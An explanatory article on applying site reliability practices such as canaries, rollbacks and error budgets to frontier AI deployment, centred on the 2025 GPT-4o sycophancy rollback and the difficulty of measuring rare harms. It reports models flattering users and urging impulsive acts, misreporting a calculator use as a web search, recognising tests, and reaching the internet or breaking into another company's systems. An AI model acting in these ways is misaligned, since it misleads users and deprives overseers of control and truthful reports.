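# Site reliability engineering practices applied to frontier AI model deployment

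## What are staged rollouts, canaries, feature flags, rollback and error budgets?

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the practice of running large online services with software engineering methods and explicit reliability targets. It began at Google in 2003 and has since spread through much of the software industry. SRE deals mostly with change, because a service left alone will often keep working for a long time, and when a service that engineers improve every day breaks, the cause is usually a recent change. Its methods help engineers make changes quickly while keeping the damage within limits that everyone has agreed on in advance.

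Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, mostly reach their users as online services too, and the companies that run them change them often. Their engineers can adopt staged rollouts, canary releases, feature flags, rollback and error budgets from SRE. But Google and others built these tools for search, mail, maps and video. Whether they suit a model depends on how each tool works and on assumptions that people running a mail service rarely had to state.

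### The quarrel over launches

Ben Treynor Sloss joined Google in 2003 to run a "Production Team" of seven engineers. Until then he had only done software engineering. He recounts in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Google's book on SRE, that he set up the team the way he would have wanted it to work if he had been a member.

Companies traditionally had developers write the software and a separate team of systems administrators run it, largely by hand, so the administrators' team had to grow with the traffic. The split also created conflict, because developers wanted to launch features and operations staff wanted nothing to break while they were on call. By Treynor Sloss's account, roughly 70% of outages come from changes to a live system. Operations staff would add launch reviews that checked for every problem that had ever caused an outage, and developers would avoid the reviews by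 calling more of their changes "flag flips" instead of "launches".

Google staffed operations with people who could program, and capped their manual work at half their time so they could spend the rest automating it. It also replaced arguments over each launch with an error budget, a number that developers and operations staff accept beforehand. How fast a team uses up that budget depends on how it releases changes.

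### Staged rollouts and canaries

In a staged rollout, a change goes to successively larger groups, with a gate between stages where a person or a program decides whether to continue or stop. Google defines a launch as any new code that makes an externally visible change to an application. It has sometimes performed 70 launches in a week, and very few reach everybody at once. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes a typical rollout of new server software, in which engineers first install it on a few machines in one datacenter and watch it for a set period. If all looks well, they install it on every machine in that datacenter, watch again, and then install it worldwide. Many of the decisions are automatic. The installation tools observe each newly started server for a while and restore the old version if the server crashes or otherwise misbehaves.

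The stages can also be shares of traffic. A rule of thumb in Google's *Testing for Reliability* is to start with 0.1% of user traffic and multiply by ten every 24 hours, reaching everyone on the fourth day, while varying the location of the upgraded servers. Varying the location matters because traffic differs by hour and region, and a fault that appears only under heavy load will not appear in a datacenter at night.

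Settings need the same treatment as programs, as Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* states explicitly. In *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues recall that YouTube's engineers released a change to a caching setting globally because they were "pretty sure" it was harmless, and it crippled YouTube for 13 minutes.

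The first stage of a rollout is usually a canary release. Engineers deploy the change to a small part of the service for a limited time, leave the rest unchanged as a control group, and compare the two before going further. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version that fails 20% of requests. If it goes to everyone, the whole service fails 20% of requests until someone fixes it. If it goes to 5% of traffic, the overall failure rate is 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%. An engineer watching only the total might mistake that 1% for ordinary noise. Comparing the versions would reveal that the new one fails a fifth of the time and the old one hardly at all, which makes it clear that the rollout should stop.

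The two groups have to run at the same time because time is one of the biggest sources of variation. Replacing the whole system and comparing figures from before and after the release is simpler, but after a Monday release the engineer may be comparing a weekend with a working day. The canary must also run long enough, and on varied enough requests, to represent the full deployment.

Google advises choosing perhaps no more than a dozen metrics for a canary, ranked by how well they indicate problems that users would notice. For a simple web service, the best are error codes and response times. Processor use is a poor metric because it can change without affecting users. Limits that are too strict raise false alarms until operators start ignoring the canary, while limits that are too loose let bad releases pass. The usual compromise is to check for crashes and failed requests in a very small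 first stage and leave subtler measures to later stages with more traffic. Google concedes that a canary "isn't really a test". It exposes new code to whatever requests happen to arrive, and some faults get through.

### Flags, rollbacks and switches

A staged rollout controls which machines run the new software, while a feature flag controls who gets a new function once the software is installed. *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) uses the example of an imaginary team rewriting an algorithm in a town-planning game. The program contains both the old and new algorithms, and each time it needs the result, it checks a setting to decide which one to run. The setting can differ from user to user, so the team can turn the new algorithm on for its own staff, then for a random 1% of players, then for all players, without shipping more code.

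Hodgson distinguishes flags by their purpose and how long they last. Some hide unfinished work and should be removed within a week or two. Others run A/B tests, which give two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results, or reserve a function for paying customers, sometimes for years. Operations staff keep a few more so that they can turn off a resource-intensive function when the service is under heavy load. Google requires its flag systems to be able to revert each change independently and immediately. Flags are especially useful in phone apps, where the company can ship code that is switched off, turn it on from its own servers and turn it off again if something goes wrong, without waiting for users to install an update.

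Rollback means returning a service to an earlier known version. *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) describes Google's attitude as "rollbacks are normal". A team that finds or reasonably suspects a fault in a new release restores the old one first and looks for the cause afterwards. Hilton advises against releasing a quick fix on top of the faulty version, because people make mistakes when coding under pressure, and even a fix that works takes the service further from a properly tested state.

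Rolling back can be difficult when a release also involves a database change. Suppose a new version of a program needs an extra database column, and engineers find a bug in the program after releasing it and upgrading the database. If they restore the old program, it has to run with a database it wasn't designed for. Hilton's workaround is to add an intermediate release. Starting from version *v*, the team first releases *v*+1, which is identical except that it can also run with the new database. The team then upgrades the database and releases *v*+2, which contains the new feature. If *v*+2 fails, the team can return to *v*+1. Hilton also recommends that a team that hasn't rolled anything back for a few weeks do so "just because", to check that it still can.

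A kill switch is a control prepared in advance that quickly disables a feature or, in the case of AI, a whole model. Google built several into NORAD Tracks Santa, a website it ran with the North American Aerospace Defense Command so that children could follow Santa's journey over satellite imagery. On Christmas Eve 2011, the imagery service received 25 times its normal peak traffic, more than a million requests per second. Google couldn't move the date, and the surge could have brought down its servers, so its engineers prepared switches that would turn off parts of the experience to protect the underlying services. They called them "Make-children-cry switches". Because a kill switch takes something away from users to protect something else, somebody has to decide beforehand which matters more.

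Walcer and colleagues want every service to have such a "Big Red Button". They describe how an engineer at Google, without one, narrowly averted a major outage by unplugging the desktop computer from which a dangerous change was about to spread.

A Google Cloud outage in June 2025 tested several of these tools together. On May 29, engineers added new quota checks to Service Control, a system that checks incoming requests against policy. They released the code region by region, but the faulty part never ran during the rollout because only a policy change would trigger it, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*. Each stage of the rollout therefore passed without testing it. The policy change came on June 12 at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, according to the incident report quoted by Willison (2025). The code had no feature flag. It did have a "red button"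 to turn it off, but that also had to be rolled out to all the machines. According to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*, engineers began work within two minutes, found the cause within ten, had the button ready to roll out after about 25 and finished rolling it out within 40.

### Error budgets

Forty minutes of outage is nearly all that a service with a 99.9% availability target may have in a month. Such a target is a service level objective (SLO), a numerical target for a measured property of a service, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The error budget is the amount of failure that the objective permits:

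error budget = 1 − SLO

Thirty days contain 30 × 24 × 60 = 43,200 minutes. A 99.9% availability target allows downtime for 0.1% of that, or 43.2 minutes, and a 99.99% target allows 4.32 minutes. In Google's *Availability Table*, a 99.999% target allows 25.9 seconds a month. Treynor Sloss says in Google's *In Conversation*, an interview about SRE, that people typically need at least two minutes to react to anything, so meeting the 99.999% target requires automatic repair.

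Large services are seldom entirely down, so Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes of downtime. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a template written for an imaginary game service, gives a budget of 1,000 errors for a million requests in four weeks with a 99.9% objective. The service would receive about 1,490 requests an hour. If the faulty release from the earlier example, which fails 20% of requests, were deployed everywhere, it would produce about 300 errors in an hour and use up 30% of the budget. On a 5% canary, it would produce about 15 errors and use up 1.5%, so a team that catches the fault within the hour would still have room in the budget for many more like it.

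Error budgets rest on the view that a service can be too reliable. Treynor Sloss argues that 100% is the wrong target for "basically everything", because nobody can tell a service that is up 100% of the time from one that is up 99.999% of the time. The user's laptop, home network and internet provider cause far more downtime than the 0.001% difference. Each further improvement in reliability also slows down new features and costs more, sometimes a hundred times more than the last, according to Google's *Embracing Risk*. After buying YouTube in 2006, Google gave it a lower availability target than its business products because the site was changing fast and needed to keep changing.

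Product managers set the objective, a monitoring system measures performance against it, and developers may launch what they like until the error budget runs out. Under Thurgood's policy, a service that has exceeded its budget for the preceding four weeks halts all changes except top-priority fixes and security fixes until it is back within its objective. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, the team must write a postmortem. The chief technology officer settles disputes about how the budget is calculated.

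Some organisations prefer to slow releases gradually as the error budget runs down. In an example from Google's *Increasing Business Value with Better IT Operations*, a team that normally releases twice a day drops to once a day when it has used half the month's budget and to once a week when it has used three quarters, then stops releasing when none is left.

Treynor Sloss noticed that developers began to police each other, a benefit he had not planned. Nobody wanted a colleague's half-tested feature to use up the error budget a week before their own launch. Operations staff no longer had to guess how risky a given launch was, which they had never been in a good position to know.

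If developers keep writing features during a freeze, unreleased changes pile up, and Google Cloud (2018) warns that a run of broken releases is then almost inevitable when launches resume. Error budgets also need managers who will enforce them. Google's *Implementing SLOs* requires an organisation to commit, in a formal policy, to using the budget for decisions; otherwise its objective is "without teeth".

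### Four shared assumptions

All these tools work well when four things are true.

A canary can expose a bad release only if the release's metrics differ from the control group's. This is a reasonable assumption for ordinary web services, because a broken server tends to return an error code or respond slowly, and a program can count both. Hilton gives a harder case, a release that fails only for users whose name contains an apostrophe. Each of those failures still registers as an error, so an engineer who breaks the figures down by version has a fair chance of finding it. A model's reply that arrives on time and in the right format but is wrong registers as a success unless somebody has built a way to check correctness.

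In Google's canary model, the harm from a defect is directly proportional to the traffic exposed to it, so a 5% canary does a twentieth of the damage of a full release. Most bugs behave this way, and Google's engineers call them bugs of order one. A bug of order two damages data that a later user will read, so the harm grows with the square of the traffic. During a rollout that grows exponentially, engineers can estimate the order *U* from the reports coming in. If traffic multiplies by *e* (about 2.72) every *K* hours, reports grow as e^(*Ut*/*K*). Adding them up from the start gives a total of *C* = *RK*/*U*, where *R* is the current rate, so *U* = *RK*/*C*. For a tenfold increase each day, *K* is 24/ln 10, or about 10.4 hours. If reports are arriving at 20 an hour, a total of about 208 so far suggests order one, and a total of about 104 suggests order two. This method only works when there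 are many small harms that someone can count. According to a footnote, the canary model covers only availability and leaves out incidents such as a data leak, where exposing a few people may be enough to cause serious harm.

*The old version can be restored.* Hilton writes that rollback has to be easy to perform and that engineers have to trust it to be low-risk. The database example shows how a change outside the program can break that condition. Rollback also affects only the service, so it can't take back emails already sent or anything that users have copied or acted on.

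Error budgets allow some failure, but not for every system or every kind of fault. Treynor Sloss himself exempts pacemakers and anti-lock brakes from his rule that 100% is the wrong reliability target. Google has also never treated all failures in ordinary software as equal. *Embracing Risk* contrasts two faults in a contacts app. If profile pictures intermittently fail to load, engineers should fix the problem promptly. If the app shows one user's private contacts to another, they should take the whole service down during the repair, even though the budget normally exists to limit outages. Falzone and Treynor Sloss went further in a December 2024 article for the computing association USENIX, writing that some Google products now have "error budgets of zero".

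### The parts of a deployed AI product

Several components produce the answer a user receives from an AI system, and the developer can change most of them separately.

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set in training and determine how the model continues a piece of text. To change them, developers train the model further or train a new one, then load the result onto the machines that serve it. Nobody can read the differences between two sets of weights the way a reviewer reads the changed lines of a program, so developers learn what has changed mainly by running evaluations, which are repeatable tests of the model's abilities or behaviour.

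The system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation to steer the model. It might set a tone, forbid a topic or explain when to search the web. The developer can edit it without training the model again, and an edit can affect every new conversation as soon as it is live.

The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the model's context, including how much of a long conversation to pass on, and runs the web searches or computer commands the model requests. It also sets defaults, which may include how much reasoning the model does before it answers. An engineer who lowers that default changes the product's behaviour without changing the model. In SRE terms, system prompts and harness defaults are configuration, like the caching setting that crippled YouTube.

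Safety classifiers are smaller automated systems that check requests or outputs and block those they classify as dangerous. Developers can retrain them or just adjust the threshold for blocking. A stricter threshold blocks more of the dangerous requests but also more of the harmless ones.

The serving infrastructure comes last. It includes the chips, the software that runs the model on them, and the load balancers that spread requests among machines. Much of it is familiar to an SRE team, but some parts have no close counterpart in a mail service, such as the numerical precision of the calculations and the code that picks each successive word fragment from the model's probabilities. A fault in either can change what the model writes while every server still passes its health checks.

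Different companies may control these parts. A business that builds a product on another firm's model typically writes its own system prompt and harness, while the model's developer controls the weights and often the serving infrastructure. Either company can change the answers on its own. To measure the effect of a new system prompt with a canary, an engineer has to keep the weights, harness, classifiers and servers the same for the canary and control groups throughout the test.

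## How do frontier AI developers release a change today?

In May 2025, OpenAI described its release process step by step in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The document is in effect a postmortem of an update OpenAI had just withdrawn, which made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, flatter its users.

### From training to launch in May 2025

In the year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers took a base model that had learned from a large body of text and trained it on examples of ideal responses. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the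 Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Adding a signal or changing the weight of an existing one changes how the finished model behaves.

Engineers have often tested many small adjustments to a model's training separately, then combined them into a single candidate. They can't remove one adjustment from the finished weights the way they would turn off a feature flag, so if the combination causes problems, the developer has to restore the whole previous model or train another one. Separate tests also can't show how the adjustments will interact. OpenAI's early assessment of the GPT-4o failure was that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause it.

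OpenAI then ran offline evaluations of the candidate's maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff also talked to it, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", to catch problems that automated tests might miss. Safety evaluations mostly tested for direct harm that a malicious user could do with the model, but also covered its answers on subjects such as suicide and health. For the most capable models, they included red teaming, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses, and tests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. If the candidate still looked like an improvement, OpenAI ran an A/B test on a small number of users and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use.

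OpenAI described only the safety evaluations as able to block a launch. It also tested for hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch. People weighed the results of the remaining checks, with no rule for what to do when those results conflicted. With the GPT-4o update, some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the evaluations and the A/B test looked good.

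OpenAI's rollout began on a Thursday and finished the next day. A rollout that followed Google's rule of thumb would have finished on the fourth day. OpenAI monitored early use for two days after the rollout, when everyone already had the new model.

### What OpenAI has added since

OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measurement or a tester's impression and the A/B test looked good. It also planned an "alpha" phase for some updates, in which volunteers would try a model before launch, and promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. It added evaluations for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, to its release process.

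In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance on AI and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one of them, so a small A/B test would reveal little about how a model handles such cases. OpenAI instead collected more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each subject. On the emotional reliance set, an automated grader scored the updated GPT-5 model as 97% compliant with the behaviour OpenAI wanted, against 50% for its predecessor. However, the right answer isn't always clear, and clinicians who rated responses in these areas agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

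OpenAI launched an update to a model already in use on October 3, and it published safety results comparing the new version with the August 15 version.

A larger addition came in June 2026, when OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* described Deployment Simulation, a way to test a model on real conversations before release. Engineers take recent conversations from users who allow this use of their data, remove identifying details, delete the old model's last response and have the candidate model write a new one. Automated graders count known kinds of bad behaviour and search for new ones. After launch, OpenAI can compare the predicted rates of bad behaviour with those in live traffic.

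To test the method, researchers recorded predictions for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour before the release of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and made similar forecasts for earlier releases in retrospect. They used about 1.3 million conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. In 92% of cases, the simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. It would also have exposed one new fault before release, in which a model used its browser tool as a calculator and presented this to the user as a web search.

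Realistic conversations also make it less likely that a model will recognise a test and behave differently. GPT-5.2 classified real traffic as a test 5.4% of the time and simulated traffic 5.1%, but it classified traditional evaluations as tests almost every time.

Deployment Simulation serves much of the same purpose as a canary release without exposing anyone to the new model, but it can't show how users would react to that model. Its user messages were written to an older model, and people may ask a more capable one for different things. The method also can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million messages would happen ten times a day on a service handling 100 million messages daily, but would probably never appear in a simulation of one million. OpenAI therefore still uses adversarial tests to look for rare and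 severe harms.

After limited internal use of a new OpenAI model exposed failures that the company's evaluations had missed, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concluded that pre-release tests must be combined with limited, monitored deployment and the ability to pause or roll back. By November 2026, an OpenAI model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to staff use and another before public release, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before a public release, OpenAI also re-examines the warnings its monitors raised during staff use, and it brings in outside testers for its most capable models.

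### Flags, versions and published prompts

In September 2025 OpenAI also agreed to acquire Statsig, which makes tools for conducting rollouts, including A/B tests and feature flags. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a price of $1.1 billion, all of it in stock according to Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI Buys Statsig for $1.1B, Names Raji CTO of Applications*. OpenAI was already a customer. In *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025), it credited the platform with "a central role in how we ship and learn quickly" and said the deal was meant to speed up experimentation across its applications. OpenAI also wanted Statsig's founder, Vijaye Raji, and put him in charge of product engineering for ChatGPT and its coding assistant, Codex.

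A later OpenAI job advertisement, *Engineering Manager, Core Experimentation*, lists ChatGPT, Codex and "model measurement" among the teams that use Statsig to introduce changes, measure their effects and roll them forward or back. The advertisement was written to attract applicants, but together with OpenAI's purchase of Statsig it is good evidence that the company uses feature flags and staged releases widely. It is weaker evidence about how OpenAI releases new model weights, because the same platform can run a flag that moves a button and one that sends a tenth of users to a new model, and OpenAI hasn't specified in these announcements which model changes go through it.

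Anthropic has published dated versions of the system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024. xAI put the prompts for its chatbot, Grok, on GitHub in May 2025. Businesses that build on a model can often request a fixed version by name. In 2025, many of the version names from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI included a release date, while Google offered preview and stable versions of its Gemini models.

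Fixed model versions let a business run its own canary, comparing the new model against the old one. People using a chat app usually can't choose when they get an update. Published prompts and dated model names help outsiders notice a change, but they don't show how many users got it first or what result would have stopped the release.

### What the safety frameworks cover

Frontier developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out how they decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them,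 and a board committee oversees the decisions.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting this framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had concluded that its next major model might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

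In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It deals with severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Before deployment, OpenAI tests whether a model has reached a new tier of risk. If it can't rule that out, it may treat the model as having reached that tier. It then judges the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and does not deploy the model if that risk is unacceptable.

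This is a gate in the SRE sense, but OpenAI decides whether to open it by making what it calls a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The OpenAI frameworks specify who takes part in the debate over each launch, but they don't replace that debate with a number, as an error budget does. They also address whether to deploy a model at all, and the Frontier Governance Framework has no schedule for widening access from a few users to everyone.

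### Which changes need a new assessment?

For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI must reconsider its safety case when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its basis for accepting the risk. The framework's three examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do, a new use or a new connection to OpenAI's systems that materially increases the risk, and a serious incident. In such cases, OpenAI completes a new risk assessment and updates the model's safety report as appropriate.

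For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether the report needs an update. It won't consider one necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed, but under this framework it can release an updated model without even those tests.

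The framework does not mention system prompts. Editing one, changing a harness default or loosening a safety classifier's threshold would require a new assessment only if it materially increased the risk. Someone therefore has to estimate a change's effect before deciding whether to assess it. This is fairly easy for a corrected typo or a new web-browsing tool, but hard for a sentence in a prompt that has a larger effect than its author expected.

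A personality change like the one OpenAI withdrew in 2025 would probably fall outside these triggers too. It added no dangerous capability, and OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as "exploratory". OpenAI would instead have to stop such an update under its later promise to block launches over behaviour, which it made in a blog post without setting a numerical threshold.

### Incidents and the missing numbers

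OpenAI's incident response plan resembles one that an SRE team might write. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff decide whether an event counts as a safety incident and how severe it is. They contain the incident, look for the root cause and notify the authorities where the law requires. OpenAI may then hold a retrospective "if needed". Thurgood's error budget policy is stricter and requires a postmortem after any large incident.

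Under its disclosure policy, OpenAI investigates any breach of a safeguard, even if no harm followed, and any employee can propose an incident for publication, 日本時事新聞 reports. If staff disagree about publishing, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

An outside engineer would still struggle to reconstruct an OpenAI rollout from the company's May 2025 account and the Frontier Governance Framework. Neither document gives the share of users in the A/B test or at each rollout stage, the result that would halt a rollout, or a maximum time for a rollback. Most of the figures OpenAI has published come from particular incidents. Restoring the previous version of GPT-4o took about 24 hours. In September 2026, a monitor detected within 15 minutes that a model in training had reached the internet. A person began checking three minutes later, and the job ran for roughly two and a half hours before OpenAI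 stopped it. OpenAI has since published one limit, a maximum of 35 seconds from a stop order to the end of a model's output, but it applies to research jobs, not the models the public uses.

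## Can a canary release catch a change in a model's behaviour?

A canary release can catch a change in a model's behaviour, but only if engineers measure that behaviour and know which changes make it worse. In April 2025 OpenAI compared a new version of GPT-4o with the old one on real users. The comparison worked as designed and showed that users preferred the new version, but that version was so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

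### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI wanted the update to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Among other changes, it trained the model with an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

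*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the company chose the version it released. Engineers made many candidates with slightly different training recipes, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations, and gave those to some users in an A/B test. A version that staff called HH stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

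The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH tried too hard to keep conversations going and gave excessive praise. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style, but three employees told the Times that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The evaluations and A/B results were good, and the only evidence against HH was the testers' impression, so OpenAI launched it.

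The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Users complained right away that it was calling them geniuses. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI admitted in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

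### A fault that users liked

In Google's example of a release that fails a fifth of its requests, every failure counts against the new version, but in the HH test flattery counted in the new version's favour because it raised users' ratings and brought them back more often. A crash or a slow response annoys users at once, so their reaction matches the engineer's metric. The two also matched with HH, but both were wrong. A longer or larger A/B test would have made things worse by giving OpenAI a more precise estimate of how much users liked HH and more confidence in launching it.

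The test also wasn't independent of the training, because OpenAI had trained HH partly on thumbs ratings and then used thumbs ratings to help judge it. A model that has learned to win approval by flattering people will do well on such a test for the same reason it did well in training. The testers' impressions were the only independent evidence about tone.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains mathematically how this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward is a score from a reward model trained on people's choices between answers. Sycophancy increases if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring ones. Suppose a user is mistaken about something, and 30 of the 100 answers a model might give agree with the mistake. If five of the ten highest-scoring answers agree with it, training will make agreement more common, even if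 agreeing answers score no better on average than honest ones.

It is less certain how strongly people reward agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of human preferences and found that the preferred responses were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest margins often came where agreement was appropriate. This suggests that user ratings are a reasonable measure for much chatbot use but are unreliable in particular kinds of conversation, and that an average over all traffic will hide those failures.

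Personal advice seems to be one of those kinds. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to search more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments or lead the user to act against their values. All three types received thumbs-up ratings more often than the average conversation. Ratings tended to be below average when the transcript showed that a user had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgments, often because the user regretted it. Users who had adopted a false belief still rated their conversations highly. Waiting for later feedback would expose some of these harms, but users can't report a false belief while they still hold it. This evidence about preferences is only suggestive, because the ratings came from people who chose to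 give them and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer.

A/B tests based on user preference can also miss an improvement in safety. OpenAI tested "safety summaries", part of its work on recognising risks that become clear only over time, and found that in everyday chats users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without them. Such a test would have given no reason to ship the feature.

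A canary release can catch a change in a model's behaviour if it measures that behaviour directly, as OpenAI did for sycophancy in GPT-5. OpenAI built a grader that scores responses for sycophancy, with lower scores being better. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the main chat model scored 0.052 on a fixed set of conversations, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. However, OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader produced the test results, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid only flattery that the grader detects.

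A canary also compares the new version only with the old one, and in April 2025 the old one was already sycophantic. This was HH's predecessor, released in late March and known inside OpenAI as GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that "the last couple of" updates had been sycophantic. A sycophancy metric would have stopped HH only if HH was clearly worse than GG, and a series of updates that were each slightly worse might all have passed. Google recommends checking absolute targets alongside the comparison for this reason. Setting such a target for sycophancy would require someone to decide how much flattery is acceptable.

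That decision has commercial consequences. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and some users said they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for February 13, 2026, users protested, partly because they found the company's newest model cold.

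### How many responses does a canary need?

Suppose OpenAI, or anyone else, has a perfect way to recognise a harmful response. The canary still has to be large enough. A standard formula, which Zarathu uses in an online sample-size calculator, gives the number of responses *n* needed in each of two equal groups:

*n* = [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] × [(*z*₁ + *z*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)]²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates of harmful responses in the control group and the canary. *z*₁ depends on the false alarm rate the engineer will tolerate when the versions are equally safe, and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. *z*₂ depends on the test's power, the chance of detecting a real difference, and is 0.84 for 80% power.

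If a harmful behaviour doubles from 1 in 10,000 responses to 2 in 10,000, the first bracket is about 0.0003 and the second is 2.80 / 0.0001, or about 28,000. Squaring the second gives about 785 million, and multiplying that by the first gives roughly 235,000 responses per group. The engineer would expect about 24 harmful responses in the control group and 47 in the canary, and would still miss the doubling one time in five.

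By the same formula, only about 32 requests per group are enough to tell a web server that fails 20% of requests from one that fails 0.1%. The formula is only approximate for samples that small, but this is why a canary can catch a broken server within seconds. For a rare behaviour that doubles in frequency, *n* is about 23.5 divided by the original rate, so a behaviour ten times rarer requires a canary ten times larger.

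A 1% canary on a chatbot that handles 100 million messages a day collects 235,000 messages in under six hours. A smaller company that builds a product on the same model and handles 100,000 messages a day would need 47 days to collect that many with a 5% canary.

Real tests usually need more responses than the formula gives. The formula assumes that responses are independent, but harmful responses are likely to cluster in a few long conversations, so that many of them involve the same person. Developers also track more than one behaviour, and a developer that tests 20 behaviours at the 5% level should expect one false alarm per release on average. Testing each behaviour at the 0.25% level instead prevents most of those alarms but raises the requirement from 235,000 responses to about 448,000.

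The figure of 235,000 also holds only if every label is correct. If a person spent one minute on each of the 470,000 responses in the two groups, the job would take nearly 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Developers therefore use automated graders, which are usually language models with written instructions.

### When the grader makes mistakes

OpenAI compares the search for rare conversations to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has it, even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

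Suppose a grader catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. In a control group of 235,000 responses, it would correctly flag about 21 and wrongly flag about 235. If the new model doubled the rate of harm, the share of responses flagged would rise by only about 8%, from about 0.109% to 0.118%. Detecting that rise with the same power would take about 2.2 million responses per group, more than nine times as many as with perfect labels.

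More traffic can't correct for a grader whose error rates differ between the two versions. A new model may write in a warmer or more formal style that causes the grader to make more errors. If this raised the share of harmless responses wrongly flagged from 0.10% to 0.11%, harm would appear to double when it hadn't changed. If the new style made the grader miss more harmful responses, it could hide a real increase.

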